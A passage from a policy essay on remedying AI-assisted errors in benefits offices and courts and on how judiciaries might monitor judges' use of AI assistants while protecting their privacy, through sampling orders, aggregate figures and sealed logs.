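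The office should send everyone affected a letter explaining the mistake, the part AI played in it, the new decision and how to challenge it. It should pay what it owes without waiting for people to apply, since most will not have noticed the error. If it has overpaid others, it needs one repayment policy for all of them. Courts have less freedom, because a judge often can't reopen a final judgment on her own initiative. She should tell both sides about the mistake immediately, while they can still appeal or ask for a correction.

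The owner allows use to resume once the assistant correctly answers several wordings of each question it failed, because a model that handles one wording may fail another. Officers also need to hear the correct figure directly, since fixing the assistant won't change what they remember.

### Logging what judges ask

Logging prompts may be harder to defend in a court than in a benefits office, because a judge's prompts can reveal doubts, abandoned arguments and a first impression of a witness. If a government or a court president could read them, they could use them to discipline the judge or steer cases away from her. Judges who fear this may avoid asking an assistant for the best argument against their own view, or use a chatbot at home instead. France was concerned enough about the profiling of judges that in 2019 it made it a crime to use their names in published decisions to analyse or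 predict their professional behaviour, even though those decisions, unlike prompts, were already public.

Much of the monitoring can be done without seeing judges' prompts. A reviewer can check the citations and facts in a random sample of signed orders, which the parties already have. Judges can take part in experiments that use closed cases with planted errors, so their answers reveal nothing about a live dispute. The paired-prompt test needs only invented requests.

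A judiciary could use aggregate figures to answer some of the remaining questions. It could publish the share of prompts that ask for something close to judging, as the JudgeGPT researchers did, without naming anyone. In a court with three judges, though, readers may be able to tell from an average who uses the tool most, so small courts would have to pool their results.

Aggregate figures can't show how a particular false statement got into an order. To trace such errors, the judiciary could keep a sealed log outside the government's control. A panel of judges from other courts could open a case's entries only after someone had shown a serious error in the signed order. The panel would report the cause of the error but not the judge's reasoning. Rules would have to bar the use of the log in promotion decisions and set a date for deleting unused entries.

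When a court runs its own reviews, judges may go easy on colleagues. Publishing the number of orders checked and errors found would let outsiders notice if reviewers rarely found any. Keeping no log doesn't necessarily protect judges' privacy, because if they use a commercial chatbot, the company may hold their prompts on terms the court didn't set.
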